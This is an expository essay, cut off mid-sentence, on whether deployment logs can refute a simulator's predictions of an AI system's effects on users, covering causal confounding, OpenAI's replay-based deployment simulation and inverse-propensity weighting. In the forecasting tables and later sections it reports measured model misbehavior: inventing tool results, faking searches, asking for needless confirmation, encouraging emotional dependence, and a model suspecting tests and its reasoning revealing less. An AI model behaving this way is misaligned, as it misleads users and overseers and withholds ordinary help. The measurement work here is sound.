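# Can Deployment Logs Refute a Simulator's Predictions of How an AI System Affects Its Users?

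## Simulators, logs and hidden causes

A simulator is a program that takes a starting situation and a sequence of actions and returns possible outcomes. Engineers call it a digital twin when it models a particular real process, such as a car, a factory line or a patient's body. Developers of AI systems also use simulators to forecast how users would be affected by changes to a system already in service, such as a new model or a different rule for passing a conversation to a person. Acting on such a forecast without checking it would be rash, and the most readily available evidence is usually the deployment log, a record of the situations the system met in ordinary use, the actions it took and what followed.

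Checking a simulator against deployment logs is difficult because unrecorded causes may have affected both what the system did and how its users fared. Researchers in causal inference have long known that, without further assumptions, logs cannot show that predictions about the effects of actions are right. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to simulators and introduces a statistical test that can sometimes show that a simulator's predictions are wrong.

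### One decision

A company runs an AI support assistant that answers customers in a chat window. In each chat, the assistant decides once whether to hand the chat to a member of staff or keep answering. The log holds 10,000 chats. The assistant handed over 7,000 of them, and staff solved the customer's problem in 5,600 (80%). It kept the other 3,000 and solved the problem in 1,500 (50%). Staff could read notes on each customer's account and then push the assistant towards or away from a handover, but the log doesn't include those notes.

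The company wants to know what would happen if the assistant handed every chat to staff. Its simulator predicts that staff would solve 80% of them. We treat the 10,000 chats as the whole population of interest, so the arithmetic involves no sampling error.

Each chat has two potential outcomes. Y(handover) is 1 if staff would solve the problem after a handover and 0 if they would not. Y(keep) is 1 if the assistant would solve the problem by itself and 0 if it would not. The log contains Y(handover) only for the 7,000 chats that were handed over and Y(keep) only for the 3,000 that the assistant kept. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes on the same unit the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". We can instead compare average outcomes over a population, using different chats for each side of the comparison. Holland warned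 that such a comparison depends heavily on how each unit came to receive its treatment.

An intervention sets the action directly, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this as removing the mechanism that ordinarily produces the action and putting a fixed value in its place. Here that mechanism is the assistant's own rule together with the nudges from staff, and a policy of handing over every chat removes both. So the company is asking about the average of Y(handover) over all 10,000 chats. This calls for an interventional prediction, which is a claim about the distribution of an outcome over everyone in a group, including people who never received the action. The 80% in the log is instead the average of Y(handover) over only the chats that the assistant and the staff chose to hand over.

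A line of arithmetic connects the two:

average of Y(handover) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × q = 0.56 + 0.3q

The 0.7 is the propensity of a handover, meaning the probability that the assistant took that action. An analyst would normally work out propensities separately for different situations, since the assistant may hand over refund disputes far more often than password resets. For a series of actions, the propensity is the probability of the whole series. Nobody observed q, the share of the 3,000 kept chats that staff would have solved if the assistant had handed them over. If staff would have done as well with those chats as with the rest, q is 0.8 and the forecast is right.

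The account notes are the reason to doubt that. They affected the decision, because staff acted on them. They may also affect the outcome, if they contain something about the customer that makes a problem easy or hard for a person to fix. A cause that affects both the action and the outcome is a confounder, whether or not anyone recorded it, and it can make the kept chats differ from the others in ways that the log doesn't show. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives a medical example. A drug makes patients gain weight only if they carry a certain enzyme, and doctors prescribed it only to patients whose lab results showed the enzyme. If the lab results are left out of the data, the drug seems to make people gain weight in general.

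Confounding can make a wrong simulator match a log better than a correct one does. Cornish and colleagues imagine a fleet of cars in which hard braking works well on new brake pads but causes a skid on old ones. Drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the data doesn't record pad age. Almost all the hard braking in the data is therefore on new pads, where it works. A simulator that models only new pads will match the data closely, while one that models the whole fleet correctly will depart from the data and look worse. The support company could have the same problem: if the true value of q is low, its 80% forecast is wrong even though it agrees with the log.

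### From one decision to many

Real chats run over several turns, which the general form of the problem allows. Let X0 be whatever the log contains before the first action, such as the customer's opening message. At each step t from 1 to T, the system takes an action At from a finite set, and an observation Xt follows. Each line of the log is the sequence X0, A1, X1, A2, X2, ..., AT, XT.

Potential outcomes extend in the same way. For every sequence of actions a1, …, aT that the system could take, the outcomes X1(a1), X2(a1, a2), …, XT(a1, …, aT) are what would follow if the system took those actions in turn. The only restriction in this notation is that later actions do not affect earlier outcomes. Otherwise, an outcome may depend on anything, including earlier outcomes and causes that nobody has thought of. An assumption called consistency connects the log to these potential outcomes. Under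 this assumption, when the system actually took the actions a1, …, at, the observation in the log is Xt(a1, …, at). Cornish and colleagues also assume that the lines of the log are independent draws from one population.

A simulator here takes a starting point x0 and a sequence of actions, draws random numbers internally, and returns a trajectory with one simulated observation per step, so two runs on the same inputs may give different trajectories. The argument does not depend on how the simulator works. It could be a set of physical equations or a language model playing the customer.

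Cornish and colleagues call a simulator interventionally correct if, for essentially every starting point x0 and every sequence of actions, its simulated trajectories have the same distribution as the real trajectories that would follow from x0 under those actions. Anyone with such a simulator could run it many times under each policy, including policies that choose each action based on what has happened so far, and pick the policy with the best distribution of outcomes.

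The definition requires a simulator to match the distribution of outcomes, not to predict the outcome for each user. Suppose that, for customers who open with a certain message, staff would solve 80% of chats after a handover, and the simulator returns "solved" on 80% of its runs. The simulator has this distribution exactly right, yet if each run were paired with one customer, their outcomes would agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cornish and colleagues regard a match between distributions as the strongest guarantee one could hope for when a process involves real chance. Whether a simulator is correct also depends on the time and the population, so if customers change after the log closes, the set of correct simulators changes too.

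Judging a simulator is more complicated when it updates its forecast during a chat. Suppose the assistant has handed a chat over at the first turn and the simulator now forecasts the rest. The forecast could describe all chats, had the assistant handed each of them over at the first turn, or only the chats it did hand over, which staff had helped to pick with the notes in front of them. When hidden causes affected the choice, these groups differ, and a simulator can be right about one but wrong about the other. For the first group, where the action is imposed, Cornish and colleagues show that a forecast is correct exactly when the simulator meets the definition above and its forecasts at different steps agree with one another. Checking that agreement requires no real data. A developer who cares about the second group can treat the logged history as part of X0 and apply the definition from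 there.

### What a developer can rerun

An AI system affects a user through a causal chain that runs from a context (the conversation so far) to the system's response, and from the response to an outcome for the user. Part of this chain can be inspected directly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) bases its analysis on the split between these two steps. In its setting, users choose between models, and a hidden state of the user affects both the choice and the score the output receives. For example, a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly. In coding, a difficult repository may influence both which assistant a developer uses and whether the patch works.

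However, the hidden state does not directly affect the output. A model that keeps no memory between calls produces text only from its input and its own randomness, whoever is asking. A developer who has stored the input can therefore run a different model on it to get what that model would have written, a method called replay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI, in work that drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. They kept the opening of each conversation between a user and the old model, had the candidate model write the next response, and counted how often that response contained misbehavior.

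Replay requires the stored context to contain everything that fed the model, which Williams and colleagues found difficult where a model uses tools whose state has since changed. They also describe their method as a single-turn approximation that may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their theorem to single exchanges for a related reason. A user's hidden state affects what the user types next, which becomes part of the model's next input, so over several turns the hidden state also affects the model's output.

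Above all, replay can reproduce only the assistant's side of a conversation. The support company can rerun its assistant on all 10,000 transcripts and read every reply it would have given, but somebody has to model how customers and staff would have responded. This is often done with a simulated user, a language model prompted or trained to act as a person using the system. Such a model has learned largely from records of what people did without any experimenter intervening. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that it therefore tends to predict the outcome typical of people who ordinarily receive an action. For the support company, that would be the same 80% already recorded in its logs.

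### Two worlds with the same log

Could a sufficiently clever analysis of the log recover q? It could not, and two imaginary worlds are enough to prove it.

In the first world, staff can see from the notes which customers pay for the premium plan. They take more of those customers themselves, but the plan has nothing to do with how hard a problem is, so staff would have solved 80% of the kept chats too. In the second world, staff can see which customers close the window whenever they have to wait for a person. They leave these customers with the assistant. It solves half of their problems, while staff would have solved none because every one of these customers would have left during the handover.

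| | 80% world | 56% world |
|---|---|---|
| In the log: handed over, solved by staff | 5,600 of 7,000 | 5,600 of 7,000 |
| In the log: kept, solved by the assistant | 1,500 of 3,000 | 1,500 of 3,000 |
| Not in the log: kept, but staff would have solved after a handover | 2,400 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Solved if the assistant hands over every chat | 8,000 of 10,000 | 5,600 of 10,000 |

The two worlds can have identical transcripts, decisions and logged results, and differ only in a column that no log contains. The company's forecast of 80% is exactly right in one world and 24 percentage points too high in the other. Any analysis of the log must give the same answer in both, because its input is the same. The second world is extreme, and a manager who knew the customers might dismiss it, but only by using knowledge from outside the log.

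The general theorem extends this to any sequence of actions that a logged user had a positive probability of not receiving. Without further assumptions, the log does not determine the distribution of outcomes under that sequence. Cornish and colleagues prove this by constructing the second world.

Let a be the sequence, t a step by which some users' actions had departed from it, and x any value of the observation at step t such that the outcome under a was not already certain to equal x among those users. Suppose a new world is identical to the old one except that, for the users who departed from a, the potential outcome at step t under a is x. The log stays the same because it contains the outcome under a only for users who followed a, and their outcomes have not changed. The distribution of outcomes under a does change, because all the departed users now have outcome x and previously they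 did not. The two worlds therefore have the same log but different outcomes under the intervention. In the support example, there is one step, a is a handover and x is "unsolved", and the construction turns the 80% world into the 56% world.

Therefore, no test of the log alone can certify a simulator, that is, show that its interventional predictions are right. If a test could, we could read the distribution of outcomes under a from the simulator's output, but by the theorem, the log does not determine that distribution.

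The theorem's condition is weak. It holds for a given sequence unless every user received that sequence, and in that case it still holds for every other sequence. If the assistant had handed over all 10,000 chats, the company would know how handovers turn out but nothing about what happens when the assistant keeps a chat. Interventional correctness requires a match for every sequence, so certification fails as soon as the system has two possible actions. How badly it fails in practice depends on coverage, the extent to which the logs contain the actions whose effects the simulator predicts. Full coverage is hard to get, since two choices at each of ten turns already make 1,024 sequences.

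Collecting more chats of the same kind does not help. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes statistical problems, which come from having a finite sample and shrink as it grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with an unlimited sample. The company's 7,000 handovers give the logged success rate a standard error of about half a percentage point, and a thousand times as many would reduce that to about 0.015 points. But the 24-point gap between the two worlds would remain, because more chats of this kind add no information about q. Manski's remedy is either new knowledge of the population or a new way of sampling it.

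A more powerful simulator does not help either. Neural networks can approximate practically any function, but training one on enough logs does not generally teach it the causal structure. Xia and colleagues prove that for any causal system in the class they study, some neural model reproduces it perfectly, including its behavior under interventions. They also prove that a neural model that matches the system's observational data is not, in general, guaranteed to match its behavior under interventions. The systems for which that guarantee holds form a set of measure zero, meaning almost none. Many networks fit the same log, and training on that log gives no basis for choosing among those that differ on what happens under an intervention.

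### Why refutation survives

Logs can still help refute a simulator, even though the theorem shows that they cannot certify one. Certifying a simulator means establishing from data a statement H that, if true, implies the simulator is correct. To refute it, one only has to show that H is false, where H is now a statement that must be true if the simulator is correct. This does not require knowing the distribution of Y(handover). It is enough to find a fact that holds in every world compatible with the log and contradicts the simulator's output.

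Some facts about the new policy hold in every world that could have produced this log. Staff solved 5,600 chats after a handover, and they would solve those same chats if the assistant handed over everything, whatever the notes contained. The log doesn't show whether staff would have solved the 3,000 chats that the assistant didn't hand over, so the share solved under the new policy could be anywhere from 56% to 86% (the no-assumption bounds). A rival simulator that forecasts only 50% is therefore wrong in every such world, including the 80% world and the 56% world.

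Cornish and colleagues take the strategy from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a theory but never conclusively prove it. Passing even a hundred such tests would therefore not show that a simulator is correct. For example, simulators that forecast 57%, 80% and 85% would all pass this test, though at most one of them is right.

### What would make certification possible

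Certifying a simulator becomes possible again if one is willing to assume, or able to arrange, certain things about how the data arose. In the deterministic case, the recorded history and the action fix the next observation exactly, so a hidden cause has nothing left to influence. Cornish and colleagues prove that such data are free of unmeasured confounding, and they think determinism is reasonable for some low-level physics and engineering. In Holland's everyday example, someone who flicks a light switch on and off feels entitled to say what both positions do, but only because they assume that the room behaves the same way each time, which nobody can test. Such an assumption is hard to believe of customers, since two people can type identical messages and want different things.

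Another approach is to record every cause of the action that also affects the outcome. Each action must then depend only on what the log contains and on chance unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the company adds the notes to its log and finds 3,000 customers with a warning flag. The assistant had handed over 1,000 of the flagged chats, and staff solved 500 of those. It had handed over 6,000 of the 7,000 unflagged chats, and staff solved 5,100. These add up to the old totals. If the flag alone influenced both the decision and the result, the kept chats in each group resemble the handed-over chats in that group. Staff would then solve 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 85%, or 74.5%, of all chats if every chat were handed over, so the simulator's 80% was too high. The calculation also needs some handovers in each group. If no flagged chats had been handed over, the 50% would be missing and the log again could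 not determine the answer.

The word "only" makes this assumption hard to meet. Even if the fleet owner has recorded the age of the brake pads, the weather may also matter, and if the weather is recorded, something else may. Cornish and colleagues report wide agreement that the assumption rarely holds for typical datasets about uncertain processes. AI systems can be an exception, since software that chooses from its logged inputs and its own random draws satisfies the assumption by design. The support assistant would have satisfied it if staff had not intervened.

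Randomisation meets the same condition without requiring a list of causes. If the assistant had made each decision by flipping a weighted coin, the notes could not have influenced it. The 3,000 kept chats would then be a fair sample of all chats, q would equal 0.8 apart from chance variation, and the company could have taken its 80% forecast as confirmed.

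## The case for trusting a simulator that reproduces past use

An engineer could object that nobody proves the assumptions behind a weather model either. People trust it because its forecasts keep coming true. On this view, a developer should hold back part of the recorded traffic and check that the simulator can forecast it. The developer should also write down a forecast before each release, measure what happens, and publish the forecast and the result. If the forecasts were accurate release after release, that record would justify trusting the simulator, whatever hidden causes influenced the logs.

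This argument is better than it may seem, because a release is an intervention. The developer replaces the old model with the new one, and the traffic that follows shows how the new model behaves. A forecast made before the release can therefore fail in a way that a fit to old logs cannot. OpenAI does much of this with a method it calls deployment simulation.

### How deployment simulation works

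Williams and colleagues replay past conversations to forecast how often a candidate model will misbehave. They randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the old model, stripped of identifying information, and the candidate model answers each one given the conversation up to that point (the prefix). An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, marks responses that show known kinds. The share of marked responses is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the two rates.

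For any one kind of misbehavior, let r(new → old) be the forecast, meaning the rate when the new model answers prefixes from the old model's deployment. Let r(new → new) be the rate when it replays prefixes from its own deployment, and r(new) the actual rate after release. Then:

r(new → old) / r(new) = [r(new → old) / r(new → new)] × [r(new → new) / r(new)]

The first factor on the right reflects how much people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. The second reflects how faithfully the replay reproduces the production system, including its settings and tools. The two errors can partly cancel, and nobody can separate them until people have had conversations with the new model.

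The researchers score a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5.

The 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and come from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. It excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so its rates describe only the remaining use.

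### The record so far

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. The category figures for GPT-5.4 in the full paper give the same median error. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Both figures need a baseline for comparison. Many kinds of misbehavior are about as common under one model as under the next, and by the paper's data, using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would also have given a median error of about 1.5. The correlation arises partly because some categories are far more common than others under every model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this naive rule, but the results did not support it. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, though its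 average score was no better (p = 0.66).

Simulation is more useful where a rate changes. Of the 11 categories in which the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it beat the naive rule in 8. Some of its best and worst forecasts were these:

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
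| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation predicted a tripling that could not be seen in the old rates. In the last row, its prediction was off by a factor of 21, and the naive rule would have been much closer.

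A decision about release may only require knowing whether a problem will grow or shrink. To predict this, the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that faults common to both runs cancel out. Over the three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%). A standard OpenAI test, built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly, predicted 7 correctly (54%). With small changes included, simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the standard test on 16. Adding the other tracked categories, such as lying about tools, lowers simulation's accuracy on large changes to 84%.

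The researchers worked out the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact, but they made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new set on April 20, when the model was already in use, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

Most of the largest errors came from the second factor in the equation, the gap between the replay and the production system. Engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict how users will change, so these errors weaken the case for trusting the simulator less than they seem to. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5, which suggests that the switch from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's made only a moderate difference to these rates. But the two models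 are closely related, and the researchers warn against assuming the same after a large jump in capability.

Rare behavior is harder to measure, and OpenAI does not expect the method to work for anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a run of one million has about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one case. The audit can find more common problems, including ones that nobody had thought to count. The false searches in the last row of the table first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found them before its release. But they were the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these deployments, so the evidence that the audit can detect new problems comes from one example.

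The record since then has a gap. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 traffic to estimate rates for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation had since changed too much for a fair check of those estimates. The card also forecasts rates for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, including 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 responses, and reports a median error of only 1.2 when GPT-5.5 was replayed on its own traffic. That error measures how faithful the replay is, and a developer can compute it without making any forecast. If trust is to come from a record of forecasts, the unchecked GPT-5.5 estimates matter more than an improvement in the replay.

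### Public conversations and simulated tools

Outside researchers can't replay private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users shared these conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of the conversations as prefixes, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic.

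Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same with five OpenAI models. About 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate, which is loose but informative when the rates span four orders of magnitude. For six categories connected with agentic work, in which a model carries out longer tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so replaying them recreates few of the situations in which such failures arise.

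Tools whose state has changed make agents especially hard to replay, since a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies. To make the replies realistic, they gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. They then gave a judge model pairs of continuations from coding work by OpenAI staff, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

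OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The simulation was somewhat easier to spot this time, with the judge choosing the simulated run 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the suspicion the models expressed does not explain the difference.

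A more basic difficulty is that the original run gives the tool simulator little help when the new model acts very differently from the old one. The judge's verdict is an average over all runs, so it may hide poor realism in the runs where the two models behave most differently.

### What a good match leaves untested

The actual rate of misbehavior depends on how often each context comes up and how often the model responds badly in it. Replay tests the new model's responses but takes the contexts from users' conversations with the old model, so it misses conversations that the new model would have steered elsewhere. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and did not get meaningfully better estimates. That is a reason to keep the method simple when counting bad responses, but it doesn't show that longer conversations would leave users in the same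 state.

Replay forecasts what the model will write, not what will happen to the user. The grader for "encouraging emotional dependence" marks only the model's text, so even a perfect forecast of how often it marks a response would not show how many users came to depend on the model.

A good match with the log is much weaker evidence for a simulator of outcomes, which the support company needs to forecast how its customers would fare. Suppose its simulator returns "solved" for 80% of the chats that the assistant hands over to staff and 50% of those it keeps. The next month, there are another 10,000 chats under the same rule, with the same nudges from staff. The simulator forecasts exactly the right number of solved problems, 5,600 by staff and 1,500 by the assistant, and it is right again the month after. Then the company decides to hand over every chat, and the simulator forecasts 8,000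 solved problems. In the 56% world, where the customers left with the assistant are those who won't wait for a person, the true number is 5,600.

Testing on held-out chats did not reveal the problem because those chats came from the same process as the rest. Held-out data guard against overfitting, in which a simulator learns accidents of its training sample that don't recur. But the hidden cause recurs here, since staff steer impatient customers away from the queue every month, so every month's log makes handovers look equally good. The comparison with weather models also fails here, because their record comes from predicting weather that nobody interferes with, whereas the company wants to know what will happen once it changes how customers are treated. Cornish and colleagues found that a close match could mislead in practice too, with a simulator of human physiology.

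Builders of recommender systems have faced the same problem. They trained simulators on logs of clicks and checked them against further clicks, although the old recommender had decided what each user saw. For chat systems, developers now use simulated users, which can write free text and react to whatever the system does. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra in long mental-health conversations with simulated users whose messages depend on what the model has just written, so the conversations do not rely on a fixed prefix. But OpenAI made these conversations deliberately difficult and cautions that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Forecasting ordinary outcomes this way would also require evidence that the simulated users respond as real ones do.

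### What a check after release adds

A defender of this view can reasonably reply that the company can test the simulator by handing every chat over to staff. If staff solve 5,600 problems in the first month instead of the forecast 8,000, the company learns that the forecast was wrong, which it could not have learned from any quantity of old logs. If they solve 8,000, that is evidence for the simulator, because the new log includes customers whose response to a handover was previously unknown. A series of such successes would be much stronger evidence than a close fit to old data.

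Even so, a before-and-after check assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. Suppose that in the month of the switch, the company also hires enough people to eliminate waiting. The impatient customers now stay, staff solve 80% of their problems too, and the total comes to 8,000. This matches the forecast, although the switch alone would have produced 5,600. The company might then trust the simulator's next forecast without good reason. An unrelated change could also make a good simulator look bad.

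Such changes are common. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes were between models. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model. When a forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the simulator was wrong or the traffic had changed. Where users choose between models, as in the setting that Jin and Syrgkanis study, the people who pick the new model may also differ from those who stay with the old one, so the new model's traffic doesn't show how it would do with everyone.

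The check also depends on the grader. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release, so the two rates are comparable but subject to the same errors. If the grader misses a certain kind of deception in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are too low. For misalignment, the grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than that of earlier models.

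A forecast can be scored only if users get the model it describes. If the simulator predicts behavior bad enough to stop the release, or to make the developer retrain the model first, users never get that model. A published record could therefore contain mostly forecasts of acceptable behavior, with little evidence of how reliable the simulator is when it predicts trouble.

Finally, past success has to carry over to the next change. There is good reason to expect this of replay, at least where the contexts stay similar, because replay runs the model that users will actually use. A simulator of outcomes lacks this advantage. The support company's simulator might correctly forecast the effects of three new greetings and still be wrong about handing over every chat, since none of the greetings put an impatient customer in a queue. A good record of forecasting responses also doesn't establish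 that a method can forecast effects on users. To establish that, a developer would have to forecast those effects and measure them after release, allowing enough time for them to appear. The GPT-5.4 check covered the period from 7 to 21 days after release, which is long enough to count bad responses but too short to detect a dependence that takes months to develop.

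## The case for relying on recorded random choices

Hospital records leave out some of the reasons doctors chose treatments, but a program usually chose the actions in an AI system's log, and the operator has that program. If the operator also records the program's inputs and the probability of each choice, and if every relevant action had some chance of being chosen, the log works much like an experiment and can support a simulator's prediction as well as refute it.

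Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, set out this view for the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. They describe the system as a chain of functions from a user's intention to a query, then to scores and a page layout, and then to clicks. Bing's engineers know the functions in the middle because they wrote them, but they don't know how an intention becomes a query or how a page leads to a click. The engineers don't need to know the user's part if the part they control makes some random choices and records them.

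The support company could do the same by letting the assistant draw each decision at random, without nudges from staff, and logging the probabilities.

### Weighting by the recorded probability

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would perform from logs collected under an old one. Its simplest method is inverse-propensity weighting. Let p be the probability that the assistant hands over a particular chat, given everything it takes into account. Score the chat Y/p if the assistant hands it over, where Y is 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise, and score it 0 if the assistant keeps it. Before the draw, the expected score is

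p × Y(handover)/p + (1 − p) × 0 = Y(handover)

The average score therefore estimates the average of Y(handover) over all chats, including those that the assistant kept. For any action a and N logged chats:

estimate = (1/N) × sum of Y/p over the chats that received a

For a series of actions, p is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the new rule also chooses at random, the weight on each outcome is the new probability divided by the old one. Y can be any recorded fact about what happened after the action, such as whether the customer left within two minutes, so a developer can check a simulator's predicted distribution one fact at a time.

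This works only if p is the probability that the assistant actually used, p is above zero for every chat, and chance alone settles the draw once p is fixed. The handling of one chat must also not affect the outcome of another. That condition is a problem here because handing over every chat would lengthen the queue, and patient customers might start to leave too. The log records how handovers turn out only at the workload staff had at the time. Bottou and colleagues state a similar assumption and advise operators to track extra measures of user satisfaction that would reveal when it fails.

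The company doesn't have to log everything the assistant took into account, as long as it logged p at the moment of the decision. It needs those inputs only to work out what a different rule would have done or to check predictions about particular groups.

Suppose the assistant hands over 80% of chats that open with a long message and 20% of those that open with a short one. Suppose also that the company is in the 56% world. Of the 3,000 customers who won't wait for a person, 750 write long messages and 2,250 write short ones, but nobody knows who they are. On average, the log would look like this:

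| | Long first message | Short first message |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Handed over | 4,800 | 800 |
| Solved by staff | 3,360 | 280 |
| Weight of each solved chat (1/p) | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted total | 4,200 | 1,400 |

Staff solved 65% of the chats they received (3,640 of 5,600). The weighted estimate is (4,200 + 1,400)/10,000, or 56%, which is the true value. Its standard error is about one percentage point, so the simulator's forecast of 80% is clearly wrong. The log now supports a rival forecast of 56%, because it places the true figure within about two points of that forecast. The original log was consistent with any figure from 56% to 86%.

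Bottou and colleagues tested this approach on live traffic. Bing sets a minimum score that an advertisement must reach to appear above the search results. For five weeks, they multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on 22 million result pages. They used the log to estimate what would have happened with other minimums, then compared the estimates with a second portion of traffic where the minimum was actually about 18% lower. The estimates of advertisements, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the measured values. Compared with ordinary traffic, the randomisation slightly raised the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

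Researchers can check many predictions against a single log of random choices. An A/B test, which compares two versions of a system on randomly chosen users, needs new traffic for every new version. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) estimates that evaluating a billion rules from a randomised log takes as much data as 21 A/B tests.

### Rare actions and long replies

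The estimate becomes noisy when p is small. If μ is the chance that a given kind of chat would end in success under the action, and V is the average of μ over all chats, the estimate's variance is

(1/N) × (average of μ/p − V²)

If the assistant handed over only 1% of the chats with short messages, the log would contain 40 such handovers, each with a weight of 100, and 14 of them would succeed. One more or one fewer success would move the estimate by a point, and the standard error would be almost four points.

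This problem is much worse for sequences of choices. If the assistant flips a fair coin at each of ten turns, each possible sequence has a probability of 1/1,024, so about ten of the 10,000 chats will follow any given one. With a success rate of 56%, the standard error is about 24 points, as large as the gap between the 80% world and the 56% world.

A common response is to drop or cap the largest weights. Bottou and colleagues drop them and then allow for what the dropped cases could have contributed. In the example with 1% handovers, dropping every weight above 50 removes all the short messages. The long ones contribute 42 percentage points, and the short ones could contribute anything from 0 to 40, so the estimate ranges from 42% to 82%. The forecast of 80% falls within this range, so the logs would not refute it. Collecting more chats of the same kind would not narrow the range, but raising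 the chance of handover for short messages would.

Free text is the extreme case because a language model can write so many different replies that the old model gives almost no probability to most of what a new model would write, as *The Replay Gap* (2026) points out. Suppose the new model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a 100-token reply 1.1 times the probability the old model did. The reply's weight is then 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. The probabilities may also be hard to get. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that an analyst can in principle compute the probability of a whole reply, but that its reliability depends on the provider's interface.

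Operators can avoid part of this problem by randomising a small decision, such as whether to hand over a chat or which model answers it. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose using the randomness in how a model generates its replies. The operator logs the reply the user saw, a second reply the model could have given, and the ratio of their probabilities. When only one of the two is friendly, chance decided whether the user received a friendly reply, so the pair is an experiment on one person. A suitably weighted average of the outcomes over many such pairs estimates the effect of friendly replies, even if unrecorded causes influenced which two replies were in each pair.

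The operator can therefore directly check a simulator's predictions of how users react to friendliness. The measured effect includes anything else that tends to come with friendliness in this model's replies, such as length. It doesn't show how users would react to a new model whose replies this one would almost never produce. Generating the second reply roughly doubles the compute needed for each logged exchange, though the operator can do this later for a sample of exchanges.

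### How much to randomise

Random choices can give users worse service, so an operator will want to learn as much from them as possible. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) work out which probabilities make the weighted estimate most precise. They find a tradeoff between trying the actions that the new rule would take (coverage) and trying the actions that tend to succeed (reward). Reward matters because a success adds its full weight to the estimate and a failure adds zero, so successes under rarely tried actions, which can carry large weights, cause much of the noise.

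For a known new rule and known success rates, the best logging probability of each action is proportional to

(probability under the new rule) × √(success rate)

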